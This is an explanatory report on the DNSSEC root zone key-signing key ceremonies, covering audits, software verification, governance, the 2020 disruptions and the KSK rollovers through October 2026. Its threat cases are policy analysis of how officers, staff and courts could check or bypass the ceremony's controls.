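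IANA keeps records of what happens between ceremonies. The *Root Zone KSK Operator Audit Logging Procedure* (2025) requires staff to compile an "audit bundle" after each ceremony, covering the whole period since the site's previous bundle. It includes the access system's record of every successful or failed attempt to enter, change to access rights and emergency override. Staff seal each bundle in a tamper-evident bag, and anyone who later opens it must sign a log sheet kept with it.

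Outsiders don't get to see the access records, which are not among the files on the February ceremony's page. IANA's policy forbids disclosing system logs to anyone who doesn't need them for their job or to investigate an incident, unless the security team approves an exception. Some secrecy is justified, since the records could help a burglar learn the staff's movements. But the secrecy leaves the public with the least evidence about the period when a theft is most likely.

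### What a witness can attest

Everyone physically present signs the ceremony script, and the internal witness also signs an attestation. Some volunteers publish their own statements as well. Kolkman considered publishing a statement one of his two duties as an officer, along with helping to open the deposit boxes.

After the 25th ceremony, in May 2016, Kolkman attested that staff had followed the script, except that Punky Duero had run the session instead of Francisco Arias (Kolkman (2016), in *25th DNS Root Key Ceremony*). The departure was trivial, but a statement this specific is easy to check against the recording. Kolkman published it under his own name on the website of his employer, the Internet Society, where ICANN could not edit it.

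However, witnesses can attest only to what they could see. After the 29th ceremony, Kolkman reported that staff had introduced new software and that he had not audited or reviewed the code. An honest witness could therefore certify that staff typed every command correctly even if the software did something that nobody in the room could see.

### Checking the software

The laptop has no hard drive and starts from a disc, so replacing the disc would be the simplest way to run a malicious program. Participants guard against this by comparing the disc's fingerprint, a SHA-256 checksum, with the published value. But the software on the disc calculates the checksum, so a doctored disc could display the published value anyway.

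Kolkman checked the ceremony's operating system independently by taking a disc home. Staff replaced the system at the 25th ceremony because the old version could not handle Verisign's new, longer keys, and he kept one of the two discarded discs. On his own Mac, he calculated a checksum beginning 7da0d1c5, which matched the full value recorded at the seventh ceremony, in 2011. The disc therefore had the same contents as the one staff had checked almost five years earlier, and its own checksum program had reported the correct value.

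He repeated the exercise with a newer disc in April 2017, and this time the checksum also matched the image IANA had put online. Both times he pointed out that staff had used two discs and he had taken only one. If one had been doctored, he would have had an even chance of taking the clean one.

Someone without a disc can still do most of the check:

1. Download coen-2.0.1-amd64.iso, the 614-megabyte operating system, from IANA's page for the February 2026 ceremony, along with the small checksum file next to it. That file is only 87 bytes long, just enough for a 64-character checksum, two spaces, the name of the image and a line break.
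2. Calculate the SHA-256 checksum of the image on an ordinary computer and compare it with the one in the file.
3. Find the checksum that participants confirmed at the ceremony, in the annotated script or the footage, and compare that too.
4. Repeat this for other ceremonies that used the same version. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 56*, the page for February 2025, lists it, as does IANA's page for August 2026.

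The second step alone proves very little, because anyone who could replace the image on IANA's server could also replace the checksum file. The third step is stronger, because the forger would also need to alter records that people made and signed in the room. The fourth would reveal whether IANA had changed the software without changing its version number. If all the values match, the image online is the one whose checksum the participants saw, but confirming that the laptop ran it would require a disc from the room.

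A matching checksum does not show that the program works as claimed, so somebody also has to read the code. IANA's public repository, *DNSSEC KSK Management Tools*, contains the source of the key management software and lists what a user needs to validate signing requests independently. In its *System and Organization Controls Report* for the year to November 2023, ICANN commits to having an independent third party review the code before using it in a ceremony. The report does not name the reviewer or give any findings. A sceptic who read the source would then have to rebuild the disc image from it to confirm that IANA had used the same code for the disc.

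### Comparing the ceremony with the root zone

The signatures become public when Verisign uses them, so anyone can compare them with the ceremony's log. Based on Wessels's dates in CircleID, someone who asked a root server for its public keys on 15 December 2022 should have received zone signing key 18733, with a KSK signature valid from 10 to 31 December. A free command-line tool can fetch the records and verify the signature.

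This is good evidence against errors or fraud that would affect everybody. If Verisign published a key that the group had not signed, validating resolvers would reject it at once. Anyone could also compare the signed keys with the published log and see whether the group had signed a key that was not in it.

Seeing the correct keys in the public root zone is poor evidence that nobody made an extra signature in secret. A thief would send a false set of keys only to the intended victims, because everyone could find it if it were in the public root zone. Observers elsewhere would still see the correct keys.

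The thief would still risk exposure. A false set of keys with a valid KSK signature proves that someone misused the KSK, because nobody could make that signature without it. A victim who saved a copy could publish it, and anyone could check the signature and look for those keys in the ceremony logs. But resolvers normally discard old answers, so the proof might disappear before anyone looked for it.

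### The yearly audit

An accounting firm examines ICANN's management of the KSK every year and issues a SOC 3 report, a public summary under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The latest report covers 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, and IANA (2026) announced it as the sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. The archive in IANA's *Audit Programs* lists sixteen audits of the KSK, so no audit has found an exception. Together, they cover the time from 15 June 2010, the day before the first ceremony, without a gap.

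All of these audits use three criteria:

- Security: ICANN protected the system against unauthorised access.
- Availability: the system was available for use as ICANN had promised.
- Processing integrity: the work was complete, accurate, timely and authorised.

RSM US LLP conducted the audit for the year to November 2023, according to IANA (2024). ICANN's management had asserted that its controls gave "reasonable assurance" that ICANN met its commitments. The auditors tested this claim and gave a clean opinion, concluding that it was "fairly stated, in all material respects". They also warned that people can make mistakes or get around any control.

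An audit can be clean even if some ceremonies did not go to plan. During the years the sixteen audits cover, staff often departed from the script, and a broken safe lock delayed one ceremony by two days, as the volunteer who wrote for APNIC recalled. An exception in an audit is a control that failed the auditor's test. A faulty lock need not count as one if staff record the problem and deal with it properly.

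ICANN also sets the scope of the audit. It describes the system as beginning when a ceremony starts and ending when it closes. The description excludes the systems that control physical access to the key management facilities, and the audit did not cover Equinix, which runs the data centres and guards their outer layers. But ICANN's listed commitments include restricting access to the rooms and safes, so it is unclear how thoroughly the auditors examined the months between ceremonies. The description is also inconsistent about where the smartcards that activate the HSM are kept, placing them in the equipment safe in one passage and in the officers' deposit boxes in another.

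The auditors signed the report on 16 July 2024, more than 19 months after the start of the period it covers, so an audit is a slow way to learn about a problem. This audit also leaves out Verisign's part of the work. Grant Thornton audited Verisign's root zone signing system separately for 2025.

The most common objection to audits is that the operator pays for them. An audit firm that hopes to be hired again has a reason not to upset its client, though it also has its licence to protect. One of the firm's auditors watches the ceremony in person, so the firm doesn't depend entirely on documents from ICANN.

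These are reasonable replies, but outsiders can't judge how thorough the auditors were, because a SOC 3 report does not list the individual tests or their results. IANA's registry systems also undergo a more detailed SOC 2 audit, and bodies including the IETF and the regional address registries are entitled to the confidential report. For the KSK, IANA describes only a SOC 3 audit. Giving the same bodies a detailed report on the KSK, and perhaps letting them choose the auditor, would answer much of the objection without publishing information that would help someone break in.

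### Who oversees the rules and the volunteers

The auditors check whether ICANN meets a set of commitments, one of which is to follow its own practice statement. A committee called the Policy Management Authority controls that statement and the other documents about the KSK. According to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025), the committee's voting members are the chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN departments, or people they designate. The charter reserves no seat for a volunteer or any other outsider.

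A decision needs 75 percent of the votes, which is six of the eight. If one member votes against, the members must discuss the matter further, but a single vote cannot block it. The committee must meet at least once a year, review the documents and the audit report, and plan how to fix any problems. Outsiders may write to its mailing list, though the chair decides whether the members should discuss their messages. The committee gives public notice of important changes to the practice statement, but IANA lets the committee alone decide which changes are important.

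According to IANA's *Policies and Procedures*, the committee reviews all the supporting documents annually. Outsiders can partly check this in the change logs. The audit policy's log has an entry for every year from 2018 to 2025, but the last four record only new dates and version numbers. The log doesn't show whether the policy needed no other changes or the reviews had become a formality. The charter's log has no entry between March 2024 and October 2025.

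A security function called RKOS (Root Zone KSK Operations Security) does much of the daily oversight. It follows up on incidents, conducts internal audits, trains staff, helps the outside auditors and advises the committee. It also decides whether anyone outside the usual team may see the logs. Giving these jobs to one group of specialists is efficient, but if RKOS mishandled an incident, it would also investigate that incident and control access to the evidence. The outside auditors provide some protection if they ask for the right records.

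PTI itself vets the volunteers. Its practice statement is more specific about background checks than the public page for applicants. The check goes back at least three years and covers previous employment, professional references and the applicant's highest or most relevant degree. It also covers financial records, as far as the law in the applicant's home country allows. Someone must confirm the volunteer's identity in person from a passport or similar document. PTI also asks the recovery key share holders for their annual photographs.

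No outside body audits the volunteers directly. The accounting firm examines ICANN's controls, so it may check whether PTI vetted the volunteers, but it does not judge how carefully each officer inspects the seals. The best public evidence of that is the footage of the officers at work.

### What nobody can see inside the HSM

Witnesses see an HSM receive a file and return signatures. They cannot inspect the device to see whether it does anything else, because its protection against thieves also prevents them from opening it. ICANN addresses this mainly by buying certified hardware. However, the testing laboratory examines the design rather than the particular unit in the safe, so participants depend on seals and serial numbers for that unit.

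The published signatures also offer some reassurance. A doctored HSM could try to hide pieces of the private key in its signatures, for an accomplice to collect from the root zone. This would be very difficult because the root uses a form of RSA, a common signature method, in which each message has only one valid signature under a given key.

A toy example shows why. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the message is 4. A valid signature is a number from 0 to 32 whose cube leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. Only 16 works, since 16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4. If the device returned any other number to send a hidden signal, the signature would fail the check that every validating resolver performs. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, but each message still has only one valid signature.

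This does not help if the HSM generated a bad key. A doctored device could have generated a private key that looked random but that its maker could predict. Every later signature would be valid, the logs and checksums would match, and the maker would never need to enter the building. Outsiders cannot rule this out by examining the public key or watching the ceremony, so they have to trust the manufacturer, the testing laboratory and the people who received the device.

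## What has disrupted the ceremonies, and how has the root key been changed?

A jammed safe delayed one ceremony in February 2020, and the pandemic then kept the volunteers away until 2022, but the root never ran out of signatures. Replacing the key has been harder. ICANN postponed the first replacement by a year and abandoned the next replacement key because the manufacturer had discontinued the HSM. It switched to the present key on 11 October 2026, eight years to the day after the first change.

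### A safe that would not open

The fortieth ceremony was due to start at 1 p.m. on Wednesday 12 February 2020 in El Segundo. The day before, staff doing routine maintenance found they couldn't open one of the two safes. Part of the lock would not retract, according to a press account in Schneier on Security's *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020). Some participants had already flown in, and the repair would take too long to hold the ceremony on Thursday, the spare day.

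That evening, Davies (2020) told a mailing list in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that the ceremony might move to Culpeper, Virginia, where IANA has a complete replica of the facility. But the officers at the two sites had different cards, so those waiting in California could not have activated an HSM in Culpeper. IANA would have had to bring in at least three of Culpeper's officers at a few days' notice.

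IANA's staff chose to repair the safe. They first briefed the representatives on the fault, the proposed repair and possible new dates, as Davies (2020) reported in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*. Work began on Friday morning. By Saturday afternoon the safe was open and a new lock was going in, according to Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*. He set the start for 4 p.m. local time, about three days late. (The volunteer who wrote for APNIC remembered a delay of two days.)

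IANA could wait instead of relaxing a rule because Verisign would not need the new signatures until 1 April. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) said the fault did not endanger the material in the safe. The repair may have been riskier than the fault, since it gave people access to a safe that normally only its controller can open. After that, the officers had to rely on the numbered bags inside to show that nobody had touched the contents.

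### Signing without the volunteers

The next ceremony, on 23 April 2020, was due to take place in Culpeper, but by then the officers could not travel. The existing signatures would run out in July. ICANN's board published a contingency plan on 20 April, according to Murphy. The Register (2020) reported that ICANN moved the session to El Segundo because of where its staff were.

The officers' cards were still in their deposit boxes, and the officers had the keys. ICANN considered drilling open three boxes, but after the trouble with the safe in February it looked for another way. Four officers sent their box keys to ICANN, and employees acted as their surrogates, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). Only three keys were needed, so the fourth was a spare. ICANN planned to have only the minimum number of ICANN and PTI staff in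 the room, and no officers.

The HSM still needed three officers' cards, but everyone inserting them now worked for the organisation that the officers were supposed to watch. Staff already had the safe combinations and the guard key, so once they also had the four tenant keys, they could have used the root key without anyone else's help. The officers did have to agree to send their keys, which drilling would not have required.

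ICANN also relaxed the quarterly schedule, because nobody knew when a normal ceremony would be possible. This session and the one on 11 February 2021 each produced nine months of signatures, together covering July 2020 to December 2021, a period that would normally take six ceremonies. Wessels and Arends report that attendance was still remote in 2021 and that normal ceremonies resumed in 2022. IANA's list of ceremonies doesn't record how many officers followed either session remotely.

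The larger stock of signatures kept the root working but interrupted the regular use of both sites. Culpeper seems to have gone without a ceremony from November 2019 to October 2021. During that time, no ceremony tested its equipment or let its officers inspect the seals on their bags, so they would have discovered any misuse of their cards very late.

These are the best-documented disruptions. IANA's list up to July 2025 shows no lost box key or drilled box, but it gives only the agenda for each session. The session's annotated script would record a mishap of that kind, along with the smaller exceptions.

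### How a new key reaches the resolvers

ICANN can make a new root key in an afternoon, but replacing the old one takes years, because the new public key has to reach validating resolvers that ICANN does not control. The process, called a rollover, has six steps:

1. At a ceremony in Culpeper, an HSM generates the new private and public keys.
2. About three months later, the group in El Segundo imports an encrypted copy of the private key into an HSM there.
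3. Verisign adds the new public KSK to the set of keys in the root zone. The old KSK goes on signing the set.
4. Resolvers notice the new key, wait, and then add it to the keys they trust.
5. The new KSK starts signing the set and the old one stops.
6. Some months later, the root zone marks the old KSK as revoked, and it then disappears from the set.

The table shows how far each root key after the first has progressed, with dates from IANA's list and Arends (2026), *Root KSK Rollover 2026*.

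| Step | KSK-2017 | KSK-2023 | KSK-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate the key | 27 October 2016 | 27 April 2023 | 26 April 2024 |
| Import it at El Segundo | 2 February 2017 | 19 July 2023 | 17 July 2024 |
| Publish it in the root zone | 2017 | Never | 11 January 2025 |
| Start signing with it | 11 October 2018 | Never | 11 October 2026 |
| Revoke the previous key | 2019 | Never | Due 11 January 2027 |

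Between the first two steps, the new key exists at only one site. That is fairly safe because resolvers don't yet depend on the key. If a fire destroyed the only copy, IANA could generate another after a delay of a few months. IANA put KSK-2024 on its website in July 2024, the same month El Segundo received its copy.

For the fourth step, most resolvers follow RFC 5011, a standard for learning new trust anchors automatically. When a resolver first receives a new KSK in a correctly signed set, it records the key as a candidate. If the key is still there with valid signatures after 30 days, the resolver starts to trust it. According to Wessels and Arends, an administrator can also install the key by hand, or it can arrive with a software update.

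The 30-day wait limits what a thief could do with a stolen KSK. The thief could sign a set of keys that included a new KSK of their own and send it to a chosen resolver. If the resolver trusted new keys at once, it would keep trusting the thief's key even after ICANN had replaced the stolen one. Because the resolver waits, the thief would have to stop it from receiving the genuine set for 30 days. If the resolver received that set, which lacks the thief's key, it would end the process of accepting the key.

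Automatic updating can also fail if it is switched off or if the resolver lacks permission to write to the folder where it stores its keys, so Wessels and Arends advise administrators to check both. A resolver that cannot save the new key may lose it when it restarts. Three common resolver programs, Unbound, BIND and Knot Resolver, follow RFC 5011. PowerDNS Recursor does not, and relies on the keys that come with each release. Its first full release with KSK-2024 came out in January 2025, so anyone running an older version in October 2026 would have had to add the key by hand.

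Most resolvers that follow RFC 5011 could trust KSK-2024 from 10 February 2025, but ICANN waited another 20 months before using it. Mitchell (2024), who directs IANA's technical services, gave two reasons when he announced the key. The long standby period left plenty of time to distribute it and let IANA switch to it early in an emergency. Without a standby key, IANA would have to publish a new one and wait at least 30 days, while resolvers continued to trust a KSK that might have been stolen.

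### The first change, a year late

The first root key was supposed to last about five years but signed the root's keys for more than eight. Its successor was also in use for eight years. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) describes the five-year lifetime as nominal.

ICANN had planned the first rollover for 11 October 2017. In the preceding months, it and Verisign began to receive a new kind of signal, defined in RFC 8145, that resolvers send to the root servers to list the root keys they trust. Some resolvers reported only the old KSK. Others reported keys that had never belonged to the root, or alternated between reporting the new key and omitting it. The alternation could occur when several resolvers shared one Internet address, because their separate reports would appear to come from a single resolver.

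In September 2017, ICANN postponed changing the root key-signing key (KSK). Verisign supported the decision in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), saying that the data gave a lower bound on how much might break and that there was no urgent security reason to change the key. Waiting would have been much more dangerous if someone had stolen the old KSK.

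The postponement also meant that Verisign needed the old KSK's signatures for the rest of the year. IANA's list shows no ceremony between 17 August and 18 October, so the group must have made a spare set in August in case of a postponement, unless there was an unlisted session.

ICANN and Verisign spent the extra year contacting developers who had left the new key out of their software and operators who seemed to lack it. ICANN's board approved a new date in September 2018, and the switch happened at 16:00 UTC on 11 October, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported that no significant number of users seemed to have suffered lasting harm. The few known problems were far below the level at which ICANN would have reversed the change.

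It is hard to tell whether the delay was necessary. Contacting operators may have prevented failures, or the signals may have exaggerated the danger. The signals came from a fairly small population of resolvers and didn't show how many people used each one, so a forgotten test machine could look the same as a resolver that served a whole city. ICANN couldn't have told the two apart in 2017, and because the old key was still sound, waiting a year did little harm.

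In July 2026, about 3.5 percent of the resolvers sending signals still listed KSK-2010 as a trusted key, although it had been revoked in 2019. Staff deleted a KSK, presumably this one, at ceremonies in May and August 2019. Only someone with a surviving secret copy could still deceive those resolvers, so the custody of a retired key matters beyond its official lifetime.

### A new key on an obsolete device

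After 2018, ICANN planned to change the key every three years, which would have put the next rollover in 2021. According to Arends, preparations stopped in 2020 because the representatives couldn't travel, and the pandemic prevented preparations again in 2021. The arrangements that let staff sign with an existing key did not cover generating a new one. ICANN had a good reason to wait, since the representatives' presence matters most when an HSM generates a key that the whole Internet will rely on for years.

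The group finally generated KSK-2023 on 27 April 2023, the same month IANA learned that the Keyper was out of production. IANA still imported the new key at El Segundo in July, but later abandoned it. Wessels and Arends explain that the key would have remained in use after support for the hardware ended.

ICANN could not keep KSK-2023 by moving it to the new Thales Luna devices, because the Keyper limits key exports. Those limits prevent a thief from extracting the key, but they also confine it to one supplier's devices. To change supplier, ICANN had to generate a new key and carry out a rollover across the whole Internet.

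Three and a half years passed between IANA learning of the problem and KSK-2024 beginning to sign, during which the root still depended on the Keypers. IANA put two more HSMs into service at Culpeper in November 2023 and one at El Segundo in February 2024. These were presumably spare Keypers, since the list first mentions "successor" devices in April 2024. Spares can replace devices that wear out one at a time, but they would help much less against a design flaw that affected all of them, particularly if the manufacturer no longer fixed such flaws.

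The rollover reduced this danger for 20 months. From February 2025, most resolvers trusted both KSK-2017, stored in the Keypers, and KSK-2024, stored in the Lunas. If someone had discovered a serious flaw in the Keyper, ICANN could have switched early to KSK-2024, which was on another company's hardware. ICANN will lose this advantage when it revokes KSK-2017 and destroys the Keypers.

ICANN could keep the advantage by permanently maintaining a standby KSK on a second make of HSM. This would mean more devices to guard, two kinds of equipment to learn, and larger replies from the root servers, since the key set would always contain an extra key. But ICANN lost a finished key and a year's work when the Keyper was withdrawn, even though nothing had failed. A second supplier would be worth some extra trouble, if ICANN could find one it considered good enough.

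### The switch of 11 October 2026

By July 2026 more than 95 percent of the resolvers that reported their keys had KSK-2024, according to ICANN. Adoption closely followed the curve for KSK-2017, apart from an odd dip in the earlier signals. In August ICANN (2026) published a guide in seven languages for resolver operators. ICANN could urge operators to check their systems but had no way to install the key for them.

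ICANN switched to the new KSK, KSK-2024, at 14:00 UTC on Sunday 11 October, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) ("ICANN announces completion of the switch to the new KSK and its next steps"). The effects didn't appear everywhere at once, because resolvers may store the root's old set of keys for up to two days. A resolver without KSK-2024 could therefore work normally on Sunday and fail on Tuesday.

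The German newsletter Domain Brief ran its own check on the Monday morning and reported it in *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* ("The root zone's key change has begun without major known disruptions"). Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers both validated the root's keys, though Google's was still supplying the older set from its cache. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a fault on the main mailing list for DNS operators. This was encouraging, but it was slightly too early to be sure, because the last cached copies would not expire until that afternoon.

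Domain Brief found two complaints. An administrator of Zimbra, an email system, wrote that servers that check DNSSEC signatures and run Ubuntu 22.04 or older had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, leaving messages stuck. An ASUS router owner reported that the router's firmware included only the old KSK, so lookups failed whenever signature checking was on.

According to JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the switch as planned. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. The old copies had expired by then, so a failure at a large provider would probably have become obvious.

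Small failures are much harder to count. Someone whose router stops finding websites may blame the Internet provider and never hear of the root key. The quickest fix is to turn off signature checking, which gets the router working again but lets it accept forged answers. Both complaints came from people who knew enough to connect the fault with the key. A low number of reports therefore shows that most people were unaffected, but not how many turned off signature checking to get back online.

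ICANN's *Review of the 2018 DNSSEC KSK Rollover* (2019) states that all validating resolvers must have the same trust anchor, but no authority can enforce this. Large resolvers have engineers who prepare for the rollover date, while a router or an old mail server may run for years with whatever key came in its software. Waiting longer helps resolvers that update slowly but not devices that nobody updates, so ICANN eventually has to accept that some of those devices will fail.

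More frequent rollovers might reduce that number. After eight years without a change, a developer can forget that the root key changes at all, and Arends warns that operators forget the details too. A three-year cycle would reveal a fixed key sooner, when the developer might still be supporting the product. It would also create more chances for things to break and require ICANN's volunteers and hardware to be available for more ceremonies.

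### Revocation, and a different kind of key

KSK-2017 no longer signs the root's keys, but it is still published among them. Most resolvers therefore still trust it, and ICANN can return to it if a serious problem appears. That option is due to end on 11 January 2027, when ICANN will mark the key as revoked in the root zone. Resolvers that follow RFC 5011 will then permanently stop trusting it. The old key must sign its own revocation, so that only someone with the private key can revoke it. Arends gives 22 March 2027 as the date the key will be removed from the set.

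ICANN again hopes to change the KSK every three years, in 2029, 2032 and 2035, though Arends's slides joke that such plans may not hold. The next change is likely to replace RSA with ECDSA, which produces much shorter signatures. According to Domain Brief, ICANN plans to generate the ECDSA key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029.

Changing the signing method will be more complicated than replacing one RSA key with another, because Verisign's zone signing key has to change method at the same time and replies from the root will grow during the changeover. Once replies exceed 1,232 bytes, a common default limit, many resolvers will have to repeat the query over TCP, which is slower and puts more load on the root servers. To keep the extra traffic manageable, ICANN plans to shorten the RSA zone signing key to 1,536 bits.

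ECDSA will also weaken one outside check on the HSM. Unlike the root's current form of RSA, it allows an enormous number of valid signatures for the same message, because each signature depends on a secret number that the device picks. A tampered-with device could leak pieces of the private key through its choice of numbers, and an outsider could not detect this by checking that the signatures are valid.

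## What could the representatives prevent, and what is beyond them?

The crypto officers can stop an ordinary ceremony by staying away, but they can't stop PTI from using the root key. PTI's emergency procedure lets staff drill open the officers' deposit boxes and sign without them. The officers can make misuse hard to hide, because it would probably leave traces they would find. They have no say over the contents of the root zone, which a government pressed to change in 2022.

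| Case | Who would have to take part | Evidence left behind | Who could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dishonest officer uses the key | Two more officers and four employees | Access records, footage, bag numbers | PTI, by replacing the officer |
| Three officers use the key without staff | Nobody could: they also need four employees | Signs of a break-in | PTI and the police |
| Staff use the key without officers | Four employees, with a drill or copied box keys | Damaged locks, changed bags, access records | Officers, auditors, ICANN's board |
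| Officers refuse to attend | Five of the seven at each site | Officers' public statements | PTI, by waiting, replacing them or drilling |
| A US court or government gives an order | PTI's staff or Verisign's | Perhaps very little, if the order is secret | ICANN's lawyers, then resolver operators |
| Someone makes a harmful change to the root zone | PTI and Verisign | The published zone | The domain's operator, ICANN, resolver operators |

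The four employees are the ceremony administrator, an internal witness and one controller for each safe.

### Officers without staff

Three corrupt officers could not get the cards alone, because they cannot reach the boxes their keys open. They would have to recruit four employees, who could get the cards without them by drilling the boxes open. The officers would mainly help keep the plot secret, because no lock would need to be damaged and three of the people most likely to notice a suspicious bag would already be involved.

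A single dishonest officer could also do the most harm by failing to report a problem. If the officer's bag had a new number and the officer didn't mention it, a theft might go unnoticed, though others in the room could still compare the number with the record. ICANN's 2014 review listed a lack of integrity or trustworthiness as a ground for replacing a representative, but ICANN had not removed anyone on that ground by then.

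One officer can also hold up a session by withholding a card when only three officers have come, but only until the HSM is activated. According to IANA's practice statement, deactivating the device takes three officers' credentials or a system shutdown. An officer who becomes suspicious halfway through can object on camera, but cannot undo the activation alone except by cutting the power.

### Staff without officers

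Four employees acting in secret could open both safes and drill open three officers' boxes. Those officers' keys would not fit the next time they came. IANA's 2022 procedure requires staff who force a box to replace its lock or assign a new box, so the damage is difficult to disguise. But an officer who attends once a year might take up to a year to discover it.

Copied keys would be harder to detect. Under the same procedure, staff test each new lock with both of its tenant keys before the administrator gives those keys to the officer. A dishonest employee who had a few minutes alone with a key could copy it. The box would still open normally, so the officer could notice tampering only by checking the numbered bag inside. This is another reason for at least five officers to inspect their bags, as Kolkman advises.

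The building's records would be another obstacle. The system administrator holds the codes for programming the access control and intrusion detection systems, so four plotters who wanted to leave no record would probably need the administrator to join them.

### Signing openly without a quorum

Staff don't need to plot if PTI declares an emergency. IANA's key management policy requires emergency procedures for when too few representatives are available. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out what staff do if the officers cannot come but a facility is open:

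1. They tell the officers that PTI has to hold a ceremony.
2. If there is time before the root's signatures expire, they choose another date.
3. If there isn't, they film the session, write attestations and drill the boxes they cannot open with keys. Where circumstances permit, they first ask the officers to send their keys, as four did in 2020.
4. They check Verisign's request, sign it and return the result.
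5. When enough officers can attend again, PTI holds an extraordinary ceremony and gives them new box keys.

IANA's documents differ on how many officers must be present when staff open a box. The practice statement requires three. The staffing table in the 2022 procedure requires one when staff force a box open because its key is unavailable. The emergency procedure requires none.

The practice statement allows this through "variances" from the normal controls after PTI declares a disaster. PTI must limit these to what signing requires, and must document and communicate them. They need the consent of PTI's management, but not of any representative or auditor.

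The recovery key share holders seem harder to bypass, since staff cannot drill a bank vault in another country. If every Keyper failed and three share holders did not attend, PTI could not restore the old key from its smartcards. But the emergency procedure in that case is for staff to generate a temporary key, whether or not any officers are available.

The switch to Luna HSMs may further reduce the share holders' power, because five officers can now rebuild the key that protects the backups. If the credentials the officers need for this are in the deposit boxes, staff could drill five boxes and restore the root key without any share holders.

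### A veto and a witness

ICANN's 2014 review gave the representatives three jobs: enabling access to the secure materials, witnessing the procedure and attesting that staff conducted it properly. The representatives can prevent an action by refusing to enable access, but only while PTI follows its ordinary rules. As witnesses, they cannot prevent an action, but they can tell other people that it happened.

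The HSM requires three officers' cards, but PTI keeps the cards in its own safe and publishes their PIN, so it can use the HSM without the officers' agreement. If the officers took their cards home, they would have a real veto, because staff could not use the HSM without the cards.

I.e., they would also be able to do real harm, so ICANN's choice is defensible.

Ten officers, five at each site, could together stop anyone from signing with the root key, which gives governments and criminals a reason to threaten them. A card could also be destroyed in a house fire or lost with a suitcase. ICANN has accepted a weaker check on itself so that a few absent volunteers cannot take the root offline.

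The weak point is that the emergency procedure requires filming and attestations but doesn't require anyone from outside ICANN to watch or sign. PTI could fix this with little effort by having at least one officer and one auditor follow every emergency session over a live link, and by publishing the footage within days.

### How long a refusal would take to bite

If the officers believed PTI had misused the key, they could try to stop a ceremony by refusing to attend. A ceremony needs only three of a site's seven officers, so at least five would have to refuse. PTI could then use the other site unless at least five officers there refused too.

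The next ceremony should take place in El Segundo early in 2027. If PTI scheduled it for 11 February and the officers refused that morning, the signatures from November would last until 12 April, 60 days later. If PTI scheduled it for 27 February, the last day its rules allow, it would still have 44 days. If the officers announced their refusal right after the November ceremony, PTI would have five months.

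Users would notice nothing during that time, and PTI could negotiate, replace the officers from the backup pool of 12, or drill open the boxes. Its practice statement commits it to being able to restore essential operations within 48 hours of a disaster.

A strike might not count as a disaster, however. The emergency procedure defines a signing disaster as the result of unforeseen events beyond the operator's control, and officers protesting against PTI's conduct could argue that PTI had caused the problem. But IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) lists unavailable officers as an example of a "medium-level incident" and doesn't distinguish between reasons for their unavailability. It also leaves the choice of procedure to the Policy Management Authority, whose voting members all come from PTI and ICANN.

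A refusal would be much more serious if staff could not use the cards even after drilling open the boxes that hold them. PTI would then have to publish a new key within 48 hours and give resolver operators at least 30 days' notice. In theory, that fits into 60 days. But resolvers could not learn the new key automatically without signatures from the old one, so operators would have to install it by hand. Some devices failed in October 2026 even though KSK-2024 had been in the root zone for 21 months, and a change with only 30 days' notice would surely break many more.

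The officers' refusal would therefore mainly be a public protest. They would have about two months to explain their reasons before anyone's connection was at risk, and PTI would have to drill open the boxes while people waited for its response.

### An order from a US court or government

PTI is based in Los Angeles, and California law governs its practice statement. The statement lists private keys and anything needed to recover them as confidential information, which it entitles PTI to disclose if PTI believes in good faith that legal process requires it.

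PTI could not send a court an unencrypted copy of the root key, because the HSM exports the key only in encrypted form. A court might instead order PTI to surrender the equipment or to sign a particular set of keys. It is uncertain whether US law would support such an order, and the answer does not depend on the ceremony's rules.

If PTI tried to comply with a US court order at an ordinary ceremony, the officers would have a chance to notice an unexpected file and refuse. The court would find it hard to punish an officer who had stayed at home in another country, but it could order staff to drill the officers' safe deposit boxes. This would fall outside ICANN's emergency procedure, which covers only lost keys, stolen keys and signatures about to expire, but a court need not follow ICANN's procedures.

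A secret order would be harder to resist. It might forbid staff to explain a drilled lock, or require them to blame a fault. The officers would still see that someone had opened their boxes, and could say so publicly once they were home.

A government that wanted to deceive one target would find it easier to go through Verisign. Verisign holds the zone signing key, which no volunteers guard, and could use it to sign a false entry for .br. Someone could then send that entry only to the target. The officers would have approved the key months earlier, with no way of knowing how Verisign would use it.

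The US government could also refuse to let foreign officers into the country. PTI could then declare an emergency and sign without them, so the refusal would not take the root offline. The main effect would be to remove the foreign witnesses.

### Who decides what the root zone says

The KSK signs only keys, so its role resembles that of a bank's record of who may sign a company's cheques, which does not authorise any particular cheque.

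PTI and Verisign control the entries in the root zone. PTI checks each domain operator's request, and Verisign carries it out. Twelve organisations publish the zone on the root servers, but under the practice statement, they have no part in making policy or changing the data.

The US government used to have a role in authorising changes to the root zone, and in June 2005 it declared that it would keep that role, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. Principles on the internet's domain name and addressing system* (2005). ICG's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* (2015), the plan for ending US supervision, proposed to drop this authorisation step without giving it to another government. It also proposed that ICANN's board approve major changes to the way the root is run, on the advice of a standing committee of stakeholders and experts.

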